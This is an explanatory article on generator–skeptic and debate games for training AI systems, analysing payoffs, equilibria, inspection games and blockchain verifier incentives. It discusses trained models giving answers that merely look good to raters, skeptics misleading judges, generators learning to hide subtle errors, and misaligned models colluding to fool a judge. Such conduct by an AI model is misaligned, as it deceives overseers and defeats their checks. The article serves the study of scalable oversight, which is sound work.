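# Generator–skeptic games: paying claims for surviving challenge, and when such payoffs reward truth

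## What a generator–skeptic game is and what it is meant to achieve

A generator–skeptic game has two players and an adjudicator. The generator makes a claim or proposes an answer and earns a reward if it survives challenge. The skeptic may challenge the claim and earns a reward for refuting it. AI safety researchers study the game as a way to train AI systems. They hope the opposed rewards will make true claims win, so that a system trained on the game learns to give true answers even where nobody can check them directly. Some papers call the generator the claimer, proposer or prover, and the skeptic the critic or challenger.

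### One round of the game

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The generator moves first and offers this solution:

1. Fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2.
2. Thirty-three of them are divisible by 3.
3. So 50 + 33 = 83 are divisible by 2 or by 3.

The skeptic reads the solution and objects to line 3. The number 6 is divisible by both 2 and 3, so the sum counts it twice, and the same goes for every other multiple of 6. (There are 16 multiples of 6 in all, and the right answer is 67.) The adjudicator then rules on the objection. It could be a proof checker, a test, a person or another model; a person or model in this role is usually called a judge. The adjudicator does not have to solve the problem, only check that 6 belongs to both groups. It upholds the objection, so the generator loses a point and the skeptic gains one. If the skeptic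 had stayed silent, or raised an objection that the adjudicator rejected, the generator would have gained a point and the skeptic would have lost one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a game of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A generator, Alice, solves a competition-style maths problem, and a critic, Bob, writes an objection to her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, then reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice receives the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob receives 1 − r.

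A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The rewards r and 1 − r sum to one, but subtracting half a point from each player's reward would make them sum to zero without changing which moves earn a higher reward. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching strategy alone.

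In the counting problem, suppose the generator can answer only 83 or 67, the skeptic can always spot the double count, and the adjudicator always rules correctly. If the generator ever answers 83, the skeptic's best response is to object every time it does. The generator then does better by answering 67, because no objection to 67 succeeds. So the generator answers 67 in every equilibrium of this game. This result depends on the assumptions. If the skeptic cannot see the double count, for example, 83 gives the generator the same payoff as 67. The next section gives the general conditions on the payoffs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that when models train on such a game, the strategies are whole policies. Equilibrium then concerns how each model plays across all the questions rather than its moves in a single round.

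### True, surviving, believed

"Refuted" means that the adjudicator upheld a challenge to the claim, and "survived" means that it upheld none. Neither word describes whether the claim is true. If the skeptic overlooks the double count, the wrong answer 83 survives. Suppose instead that the generator correctly answers 67, and the skeptic objects that 100 divided by 3 is 33.3, so line 2 must have dropped a number. The objection is worthless, but a careless adjudicator might uphold it. Ruling a true claim refuted is called a wrongful refutation.

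The generator's payoff depends only on the ruling, not on what the generator believes. The payoff is the same whether the generator reached 83 by an honest mistake or noticed the overlap and left it out because the shorter solution looks cleaner to the judge.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, measures honesty and accuracy separately. It measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing what it believes with the facts, so a speaker can be honest and wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who in one case cannot know the truth, and in another has all the relevant information but is too paranoid to draw the right conclusion. The literature on debate often uses "honest" more loosely. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, define honesty as outputting correct answers,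 which is closer to what *The MASK Benchmark* measures as accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because a generator and a skeptic that run on the same model may share a mistaken belief, in which case neither has a lie to expose.

### The problem the game is for

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or a model score each answer and making high-scoring answers more likely. This training is only as good as the rater's judgment. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if the rater does not check carefully, the model may learn to give answers that look good to the rater but are systematically flawed. The problem gets worse with more capable models, because checking their answers carefully may take more time or expertise than any rater has.

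The game is meant to exploit the fact that people may be able to confirm a flaw in an answer once somebody points it out, even if they couldn't find it themselves. A hurried reader could easily accept 83, but hardly anyone would still defend it after hearing about the number 6. Similarly, verifying a bug in a program takes less skill than finding one. Saunders and colleagues measured how much this kind of help improves people's ability to find flaws in short summaries of texts, by comparing people with and without critiques written by a language model. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

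That is decent evidence that the gap exists on an easy task. Evaluating a summary took people around ten minutes at most, and some of the extra flaws were nitpicks. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a bad one. The gap may not exist for some questions. A judge checking a plan for dealing with climate change may need answers to hard economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the climate.

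Their critic learned by imitating human-written critiques, whereas a skeptic in the game earns its reward by winning. The post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a simple version of the rule, in which a second AI gets 1 and the first gets 0 if the second finds something that seems to us to be a flaw, and the rewards swap if it finds nothing. Most of the difficulty comes from basing the reward on what seems to us to be a flaw. The rule helps with flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. It doesn't help with flaws that are hard to confirm, and it gives the second AI a reason to produce things that merely look like flaws.

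### The 2018 debate proposal

The idea of training AI systems this way goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In that game, two agents see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The agents are symmetric, so one network can play both sides and improve by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, had recently produced superhuman programs for Go and chess.

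The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium. Their example is a question about the best place for a holiday. One agent says Alaska, the other says Bali, the first replies that your passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits. Each agent picks its strongest reply, so the exchange follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That path can be evidence about which answer is better, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which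 opening moves were good.

The paper's only formal experiment is small. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels and had to name their digits in advance, the truthful player won 88.9% of the time. These figures are not fully comparable, because the judge then chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar won if any of nine possible lies would have worked. When digits did not have to be named in advance, the truthful player won 74.4% of the time. The players were search programs with assigned sides, so the experiment is evidence about whether truth has an advantage in this game, not whether a trained agent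 would discover that advantage.

Irving and colleagues also draw an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the question q. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one player supplies an answer x and H only checks it, the question becomes ∃x H(q, x), or "is there an x that H accepts?", and the class of solvable problems becomes NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an x that H accepts whatever the opponent says?", which corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of alternating moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that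 need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, in which each "there exists" becomes a move for one player and each "for all" a move for the other.

The result assumes players with unlimited computing power who always play optimally, and a judge who never makes a mistake. No real debate meets those conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only". The assumption of an error-free judge is much harder to give up than that of unlimited computing power, which later theory has relaxed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite work on "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the two players also run in polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for problems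 in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE, the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### One claim on trial

In a generator–skeptic game, only the generator's claim is judged, and the skeptic does not have to offer an answer of its own. With one claim and one objection, the game matches the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Saunders and colleagues describe that level of the hierarchy in similar terms: an answer exists for which there is no recognisable critique. The PSPACE result therefore does not carry over to a game that stops after one objection, because that result requires rebuttals and replies to them, in a number that grows with the problem.

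Unequal roles also change the players' incentives. Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody in their game has to lie, since both agents may argue for the true answer. But a skeptic rewarded only for refutation can win against a true claim only by misleading the adjudicator. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. They want Bob to attack as hard as a motivated defence attorney would, and they count the game as working correctly even when he lies, because they care only about Alice's first answer. This demands a lot of the judge, who has to resist bad objections as well as accept good ones.

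An advantage of using a skeptic is that it always has a reason to look for flaws, whereas the two agents in a symmetric debate have little to argue about when they give the same answer. However, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. An AI asked what to eat tonight might say pancakes, and nobody could point to a flaw in that answer even if there were several better dinners. A designer who wants the best answer therefore has to make the generator claim that its answer is the best, so that a better alternative counts as a refutation.

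Players with unequal roles can still have equal abilities. Kenton and colleagues used a single model for both Alice and Bob, with different prompts. In other designs, the roles are less symmetric. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one player breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other only assigns probabilities to them.

### Training on the game and using the result

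A generator–skeptic game is mainly a training procedure, though the two players can also argue in front of a user who wants an answer. The adjudicator's rulings supply the rewards that train the models, and after many rounds the generator should habitually give answers that hold up. Once training is over, the agents in the 2018 proposal can stop after stating their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first response and discard everything else, including Bob. No skeptic has attacked the answer the user gets, but the model that produced it was trained by having its answers challenged.

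This avoids an argument over every question, but it also means that nobody contests an error when it matters, and the generator may meet questions unlike those it trained on. Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on the system's outputs during use and retrain it at regular intervals. They rely on this only where a few mistakes can do limited damage, since some bad answers will get through before the next update. Running the full game during use can also serve as a check, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They would train the models on debate first and then run a full debate occasionally.

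None of this helps if the adjudicator rewards the wrong side. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but results for weaker AI judges were mixed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges sided with the debater who used a cognitive bias about six times in ten. Opposed payoffs ensure that somebody wins each round, but whether the winning claim is true has to be tested.

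## Writing the payoff table and working out what it rewards

Suppose the generator can either make a claim or stay silent. Silence gives both players 0. The generator gains a if its claim survives and loses b if the claim is refuted, where a and b are positive. The game is zero-sum, so the skeptic's payoffs are the generator's with the signs reversed.

| Outcome | Generator | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
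| Generator stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Claim survives | +a | −a |
| Claim refuted | −b | +b |

Truth appears nowhere in this table. It can affect the payoffs only by changing how likely a claim is to survive.

### When the generator speaks

Let r be the chance that the adjudicator rules the generator's claim refuted. The expected payoff from speaking is

(1 − r)a − rb = a − r(a + b).

The generator gets 0 for staying silent, so it should speak only if r is below a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 3, it should speak only if it expects to lose less than one time in four. Increasing b lowers this threshold and increasing a raises it, but doubling both leaves it unchanged.

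Many games require the generator to answer. Alice, the generator in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, has to submit an answer to every maths problem. Her expected payoff, a − r(a + b), falls as r rises for any positive a and b, so her best answer is always the one with the lowest r. Raising the penalty for refuted answers a hundredfold to make such a generator more careful therefore doesn't change which answer is best for it.

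### The refutation rates of true and false claims

Let f be the share of false claims that end up refuted and t the share of true ones. A generator that is confident to degree c that its claim is true expects to be refuted with probability

r = ct + (1 − c)f.

If f is larger than t, more confidence means a lower r, so a generator that has to answer does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be true. If it can stay silent, it should answer when c is above (f − a/(a + b))/(f − t). The payoffs therefore favour truth only if false claims are still refuted more often than true ones after both players have adapted to each other.

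With a = 1 and b = 3 again, suppose the adjudicator rules 60% of false claims and 10% of true claims refuted. The generator then needs a confidence above (0.6 − 0.25)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 70% for a claim to have a higher expected payoff than silence. Suppose longer training makes the skeptic better both at finding real flaws and at persuading the adjudicator to accept bad objections, so the rates rise to 90% and 50%. Even a generator that is certain of its claim now has an expected payoff of 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so silence is best at any confidence. A generator forced to answer still does better with a true claim, which loses 1 on average, than with a false one, which loses 2.6.

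A designer who saw only that the generator made no claims might conclude that it had no information. Cutting b to 0.5 would make the generator claim again at 58% confidence if the refutation rates stayed the same, but they might change because the skeptic's reward for a refutation would also shrink.

If true and false claims are refuted at the same rate, the generator's average payoff doesn't depend on whether its claim is true. If true claims are refuted more often, the generator has a reason to prefer false ones. For example, if 20% of false claims and 40% of true ones are refuted, perhaps because the true answers in some field sound absurd to the judge, a false claim earns 0.2 on average and a true one loses 0.6. A generator that could stay silent would then speak only when it was less than 25% confident that its claim was true.

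Average refutation rates can also mislead, because the generator chooses which false claims to make, and its payoff depends on the rates for those claims. Suppose the skeptic nearly always catches the slips in most false claims, but a few false claims rest on a subtle error that it catches only 5% of the time. The average refutation rate for false claims may still be 60%. A generator that learns to produce the subtle errors is refuted 5% of the time, compared with 10% when it tells the truth, so it does better by making the false claims.

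Some indirect evidence suggests that truth has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, and presents this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment measured an advantage for sincerity rather than truth. A model that sincerely believes something false would presumably have the same advantage. Arguments that went against the models' beliefs also tended to get higher quality ratings in pairwise comparisons. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had an advantage. In a game that ends with the skeptic's objection, this could raise the refutation rate for true claims as well as false ones.

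### Adding costs

So far a true answer has cost the generator no more than a false one. Usually it costs more, because a careful solution takes more work than a plausible guess. If honest work costs an extra e, a generator that must answer prefers truth only when

(f − t)(a + b) > e.

The sizes of the payoffs matter again. In the example with rates of 90% and 50%, the left side is 1.6, so the generator would stop doing honest work if that work cost more than 1.6.

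The skeptic has costs as well. To separate their effect from that of errors of judgment, assume that the adjudicator always rules correctly. An accepted claim is worth V to the generator. Honest work costs the generator e and always produces a true claim; without it, the claim is false. The generator stakes B, which goes to the skeptic if a challenge succeeds. The skeptic pays k to check the claim and challenge it, plus a fee F to the generator if the challenge fails. It must decide whether to check and challenge before it knows whether the claim is true. Each cell gives the generator's payoff first.

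| | Skeptic challenges | Skeptic stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, true claim | V − e + F, −F − k | V − e, 0 |
| No work, false claim | −B, B − k | V, 0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game and use it to model police and drivers, or regulators and firms. If B is larger than k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the generator always tells the truth, challenging only loses money, so the skeptic stops. Then the generator can skip the work, which makes challenging profitable again, which in turn makes honesty the better choice. (*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) makes the same observation about SPRIG, a market for mathematical proofs in which the skeptic cannot be expected to challenge every time.)

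The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Let p be the share of claims that are false. The skeptic is indifferent when

p(B − k) − (1 − p)(F + k) = 0, so p = (F + k)/(B + F).

Let q be the share of claims that the skeptic challenges. The generator is indifferent when

V − e + qF = (1 − q)V − qB, so q = e/(V + B + F).

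With V = 10, e = 2, B = 8, F = 1 and k = 1, the generator makes false claims 2/9 of the time and the skeptic challenges 2/19 of the time. About 20% of all claims are then false and accepted, even though the adjudicator never makes a mistake. Doubling the stake B to 16 lowers the rate of false claims to 2/17 and the rate of challenges to 2/27. The skeptic challenges less often despite the larger prize because fewer challenges are needed to deter the generator from making false claims, and fewer false claims are needed to make challenging worthwhile.

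Each player's rate depends on the other player's costs and rewards. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect". As a result, some obvious improvements don't reduce the share of false claims. Halving the cost of honest work, for example, halves the rate of challenges, but 2/9 of the claims are still false.

### Fines that nobody collects

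Suppose the designer increases the generator's penalty by D and destroys the extra money instead of paying it to the skeptic. The generator's indifference condition becomes q = e/(V + B + D + F), but the skeptic's condition doesn't change, because the skeptic doesn't receive D.

| Stake paid to skeptic | Fine destroyed | False claims | Challenges | False and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2/9 (22.2%) | 2/19 (10.5%) | 19.9% |
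| 16 | 0 | 2/17 (11.8%) | 2/27 (7.4%) | 10.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 2/9 (22.2%) | 2/27 (7.4%) | 20.6% |

The destroyed fine does not change the rate of false claims, but slightly more of them get through because the skeptic challenges less often.

This is a known result about speeding fines. In the equilibrium of the model in Tsebelis (1989), *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, a higher fine leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged and reduces the frequency of patrols. Tsebelis argued that people who expect a higher fine to reduce speeding are treating the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed. Rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect as a higher fine. Reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of the police. Tsebelis accepts that a higher fine may well work in the short run, until the police notice and patrol less. Similarly, raising a penalty halfway through training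 could reduce false claims until the skeptic adjusts.

Tsebelis's empirical support is thin. It consists mainly of a 1978 review that found no reliable evidence that harsher penalties deter crime. This is weak support for his theory that penalties have no effect, because a failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

The article drew several replies. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco objected that the game should be repeated, and Ordeshook criticized other parts of the argument. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that whether the result holds depends on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first, and that with simultaneous moves it holds only if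 the set of policies is discrete and the changes in the payoffs are small enough. A subsidy larger than e, for instance, would be too large a change, because it would make truth the better choice whether or not the skeptic challenged.

The point about moving first is the most useful one for a designer. If the designer fixes the challenge rate in advance at a little above 2/19 and pays for the challenges, the generator's best response is to tell the truth every time. A destroyed fine does help here, because it lowers the required challenge rate from 2/19 to 2/27. However, every challenge now hits a true claim and loses F + k, so somebody has to cover a steady loss of about 0.2 per claim.

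The outcome depends heavily on who makes the commitment. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied an inspector who moves first and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more infractions. The example above gives an extreme version. The skeptic earns its income by refuting false claims, so if it could commit to its own challenge rate, it would pick one just under 2/19 to keep those claims coming. The generator would then make false claims every time, and the skeptic would collect about 0.74 per claim instead of the zero it earns on average in the mixed equilibrium.

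### The verifier's dilemma in blockchains

Blockchain engineers have to solve this problem with real money. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts the results to it. The results count as correct unless somebody proves an error within a waiting period, usually a week. The party that posts results puts up a stake, and others may check the results and challenge them. A mechanical check settles disputes, so the adjudicator is about as reliable as one can be, and the remaining problem is incentives.

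*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models one party that posts results and another that checks them. If checking is free, the equilibrium is the intended one, with honest results and no challenges. If checking has even a small cost, that equilibrium disappears. The checker has no reason to pay for checking results that are always right, and without checks the poster has no reason to stay honest. This is known as the verifier's dilemma.

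Landis's worked example gives the wrong equilibrium. It assumes that checking costs 1/24 of the stake, a successful fraud gains 24 times the stake, and a successful challenger receives half the stake. From these figures it derives honest results about 70% of the time, but at that rate the checker would do better by always checking. In equilibrium, one result in twelve is false, which leaves the checker indifferent between checking and doing nothing, and the checker checks 24 times out of 25. The conclusion that honesty is not an equilibrium still holds.

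The dilemma gets worse as the checking cost rises relative to the reward. In the model in Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, the checker loses an amount L when a false claim is accepted, and pays no fee for a failed challenge because it challenges only after finding an error. In the symbols used here, false claims then occur at rate k/(B + L). Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, derive the same rate for a system that checks the outputs of machine-learning models. With figures that Mamageishvili and Felten consider realistic (a checking cost of $1, a stake of $1 million and a loss of $100,000), the rate is less than one false claim in a million. Adding checkers raises it, to about 3.4 in a million with twelve, because they share the reward and can leave the work to each other.

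The mixed equilibrium can be harmless if the stakes are much larger than the costs. The 2/9 in the invented example is so high because checking and a failed challenge together cost a quarter of the stake. In AI training, k and F are the penalties the designer sets for the skeptic's effort and failed objections. Kenton and colleagues have Bob write an objection every time, which removes both the option of staying silent and the dilemma. The dilemma returns if a designer lets the skeptic pass and penalizes failed challenges. The penalty protects true claims from frivolous objections, but it also raises the rate of false claims.

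Penalising the skeptic for missed errors, as L does, seems to require that somebody eventually discovers them. Reversed payoffs have a similar effect without that requirement. The skeptic loses V whenever a claim is accepted, true or false, as in the zero-sum table at the start. A successful challenge then saves it V as well as winning it B, and the rate of false claims falls from 2/9 to (F + k)/(V + B + F), which is 2/19. The skeptic's average payoff falls to −10, so no volunteer would take the job, but a model in training can't decline it.

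Rollups nevertheless commonly destroy part of the stake, and Landis's half-and-half split reflects that practice. Mamageishvili and Felten explain that if one person secretly controls both the generator and the skeptic, a stake paid from one to the other costs that person nothing, so they lose only the part that is destroyed. A designer who destroys more of the stake therefore protects better against one person playing both sides, but has less to pay out, and the payout is what reduces the rate of false claims.

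Other methods can keep the skeptic working even when the generator is honest. Landis suggests planting deliberate mistakes, and Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that planted errors keep a checker working if they are more common than false claims would be at equilibrium. That threshold is about one claim in a million with their figures, but two in nine in the invented example. Landis also suggests hiding small rewards that only a proper search can find. If their expected value is at least the cost of searching, searching is better than not searching even when every result is honest.

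Conway and colleagues use a more elaborate method, the attention challenge. The party that ran the model first posts a hash of the result. Each checker combines the result with its own address and must respond if the combination falls below a set threshold. A checker that did not do the computation cannot know whether it has to respond, and it pays a fine if it misses a required response. If the fine multiplied by the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of checking, checking is the best choice however rarely others cheat. The only equilibrium is then that checkers always check and nobody cheats.

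The trick requires a computation with exactly one correct output, which the checker can produce only by doing the work. It would suit a skeptic that reruns a program, but not one that looks for mistakes in an essay or a proof, because no single result proves that the skeptic read carefully.

### A claim that truth-telling is strictly dominant

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol for "trustless verification" of arbitrary tasks, from software contributions to audits. An agent called a solver does a task and puts up a bond. Anybody may challenge the result, a verifier rules on the challenge, and others may challenge the ruling in turn. The protocol depends on what they call a falsification condition. Writing k for the cost of a challenge and P for the estimated probability that an error exists, it is

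B > k/P.

They argue that if this condition holds, challengers can profit from disputing any incorrect result, so the solver has no reason to cheat and "truth-telling is strictly dominant".

A strictly dominant strategy does better than every alternative, whatever the other players do. Truth-telling is not strictly dominant in the inspection game, because against a skeptic that never challenges, a false claim earns 10 and a true one earns 8. Shi and Joo also make the weaker claim that correctness is a Nash equilibrium. This is false too if honest work and challenges both have a cost, because when all solvers are honest, P is zero and no finite bond satisfies the condition.

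Shi and Joo allow for a bond that the challenger loses if the challenge fails, which corresponds to the fee F. With B = 8, k = 1 and F = 1, a challenge is profitable if 8P > 1 + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 2/9. The rate of false claims in the mixed equilibrium is also 2/9. The falsification condition therefore holds only while solvers cheat more often than that, so it can't be used to prove that they never cheat.

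The paper obscures this by using P for two different probabilities. In the challenger's calculation, P is the probability that the result is wrong, while in the solver's it is the probability that a wrong result will be challenged. When a challenger expects few results to be wrong, the first probability falls, which lowers the second. The paper's conclusion describes P as the probability of detecting an error and predicts that it will approach one as language models improve. Better models may well detect more errors, but if they also make fewer, looking for errors becomes less profitable.

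Shi and Joo's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost, which, as they acknowledge, restricts the protocol to suitable tasks. The second is that the falsification condition holds for every role, which takes the rate of lying as given when the analysis should derive it. The same problem arises one level up, where the threat of a further challenge is supposed to keep the verifiers honest.

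Shi and Joo recognise part of the difficulty. They write that when a task attracts little attention, rational agents may think errors so unlikely that nobody investigates, and they suggest subsidising challengers to look regardless of expected profit. This is a good remedy, and it amounts to the designer moving first. In the example, funded challenges at any rate above 2/19 would make truth the solver's best response. But Shi and Joo present subsidies as an option for neglected tasks, whereas the problem arises in any task where most solvers are honest and checking costs something. Subsidies also take away much of the appeal of a protocol in which the market was supposed to pay for the checking.

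### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Without the costs, the game is zero-sum again, so the minimax theorem applies as long as each player has finitely many strategies. The game then has a value v. The generator has a strategy that earns it at least v on average whatever the skeptic does, and the skeptic has a strategy that holds the generator to at most v on average whatever the generator does. All equilibria give the same payoffs, so a designer doesn't have to worry that the players will settle into one that is worse for the generator than another.

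The players also cannot both gain by colluding, because their payoffs always add up to the same total. Adding costs can make the total vary, which can make collusion profitable. In the inspection game, the two players together earn 8 when the claim is true and unchallenged, and 10 when it is false and unchallenged. Both would therefore gain if the generator agreed to make a false claim, the skeptic agreed not to challenge it, and they split the extra 2. Other payoffs allow other kinds of collusion, which are discussed later with the choice of whether to keep the game zero-sum.

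None of these guarantees mentions truth. If silence is allowed, the generator can always secure 0, and a generator that never says anything may be playing perfectly. That is what happened above, when the skeptic learned to get half of all true claims refuted. It can also be optimal to lie. Suppose the generator must answer, and the skeptic can choose between a plain objection and a misleading one, with these chances of refutation:

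| | Plain objection | Misleading objection |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | 10% | 60% |
| False claim | 50% | 40% |

If the skeptic makes only plain objections, the generator does much better by telling the truth. But the skeptic can do better by misleading the judge about true claims, and the generator can respond by making more false ones. The minimax theorem holds in this game, yet in equilibrium the generator tells the truth only one time in six. The skeptic makes misleading objections two times out of three, and true and false claims are each refuted 43% of the time.

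In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues as a zero-sum game, so every debate has a value. They separately define whether a game is "truth-promoting", based on how far the winning answer can be from the truth when both debaters play an equilibrium strategy.

To find out when optimal play leads to the truth, they study a simple game in which the world has many independent features and each argument reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on what it sees but hears only N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, and optimal play leads to the truth. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

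One of their hard questions asks whether all of a long list of conditions hold. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, and each debater can make five arguments. Suppose also that all ten do hold. The debater arguing for "yes" reveals five that hold, and the other fills its turns with irrelevant facts. The judge sees five conditions still open and puts the chance that they all hold at 1/32, so both debaters do best by answering 1/32 from the start, although the true answer is 1. Neither has said anything false. The answer to another question depends on whether the number of features with a certain value is odd or even, so a single missing feature leaves the judge at fifty-fifty. In a third, a debater can raise an unlikely problem that takes the opponent a whole turn to explain away, and can keep doing so until the judge runs out of patience.

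Kovařík and Carey's practical test is to swap the order in which the debaters speak. If the payoff changes a lot, the game is probably far from promoting truth, because in their model the largest error under optimal play is at least half the advantage that speaking last can bring. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports an advantage for the second speaker, which is a warning sign of this kind, though the debaters were language models and nobody knows how close they came to optimal play.

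## Choosing who rules on a challenge

Whether the payoffs favour truth depends on f, the share of false claims that are refuted, and t, the share of true claims that are refuted. The adjudicator strongly affects both. The most reliable adjudicator is a label the designer knows in advance. An external check, such as running a program on one test input, is less reliable but works on unlabelled answers. A judge who reads the arguments can rule on almost anything but makes the most mistakes.

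| Adjudicator | Main cost | Tasks it covers | How its errors enter the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known label | Obtaining correct answers beforehand | Problems that somebody has already solved | Wrong labels train the skeptic to make the same mistakes |
| External check of one objection | Building the check, then one run per objection | Claims that fail if a single testable requirement fails | The skeptic can look for objections that the check wrongly upholds |
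| Judge who reads the arguments | Reading time or model calls | Almost any question people can argue about | Both players can pick arguments that mislead the judge |

### Labels known in advance

A designer who already knows which claims are true can reward correct answers without any skeptic. Those true-or-false labels are more useful for training a skeptic that will later work on unlabelled claims. In games built for this purpose, the generator rewrites a correct step from the solution to a maths problem to make it wrong. The skeptic sees both intact and altered steps and must say which are correct.

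Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use such a game to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Their training problems come with full correct solutions, and a set of rules compares each altered step with the original. The rules test, for example, whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent and whether the units match. These are the payoffs, with the generator's first:

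| | Skeptic accepts the step | Skeptic rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| Altered step is wrong | +1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Altered step is still correct | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |

A wrong step earns the generator more than a correct one whatever the skeptic does, so making errors is strictly dominant. If the training works, it produces a good skeptic and a generator that shouldn't be used to answer questions, because it is skilled at hiding mistakes.

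*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver model to judge whether an altered step is wrong, so it doesn't need a reference solution for each step. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the alteration. The skeptic then gets +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator gets the opposite. The generator also loses if its alteration doesn't stop the solver from succeeding.

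This method needs only the final answer to each problem, but the label is a proxy for whether a step is correct. The solver could fail to recover from a correct but confusing step, or recover easily from a wrong one. The strict threshold should remove many of these doubtful cases. When the generator was trained without the penalty for harmless alterations, only 12.1% of its alterations derailed the solver, down from 21.5% before the game began.

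After two rounds, the skeptic's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labeled solution steps, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. The improvement depended on evenly matched players. After the first round, the generator fooled the updated skeptic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those uneven games lowered the skeptic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got their final result by having the same generator play the older skeptic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

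Average accuracy doesn't show the two rates that matter for the payoffs. On DeltaBench, a test with longer chains of reasoning, training reduced the skeptic's rejection rate from 64.0% to 52.8% for wrong steps and from 54.1% to 31.8% for correct ones. The skeptic missed more errors, but its false alarms fell by much more, so the gap f − t grew from 9.9 to 21.0 percentage points. A new generator rewarded according to the trained skeptic's verdicts would have a stronger incentive to be right than under the untrained one, although the skeptic would miss nearly half of its wrong steps.

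Juneja and colleagues tried that second stage with their own skeptic, using its scores to train a different model. That model then solved 86.8% of the problems in a standard maths test, compared with 80.0% when it was trained only on whether its final answers were correct. This is their most relevant result for a designer who wants a better generator.

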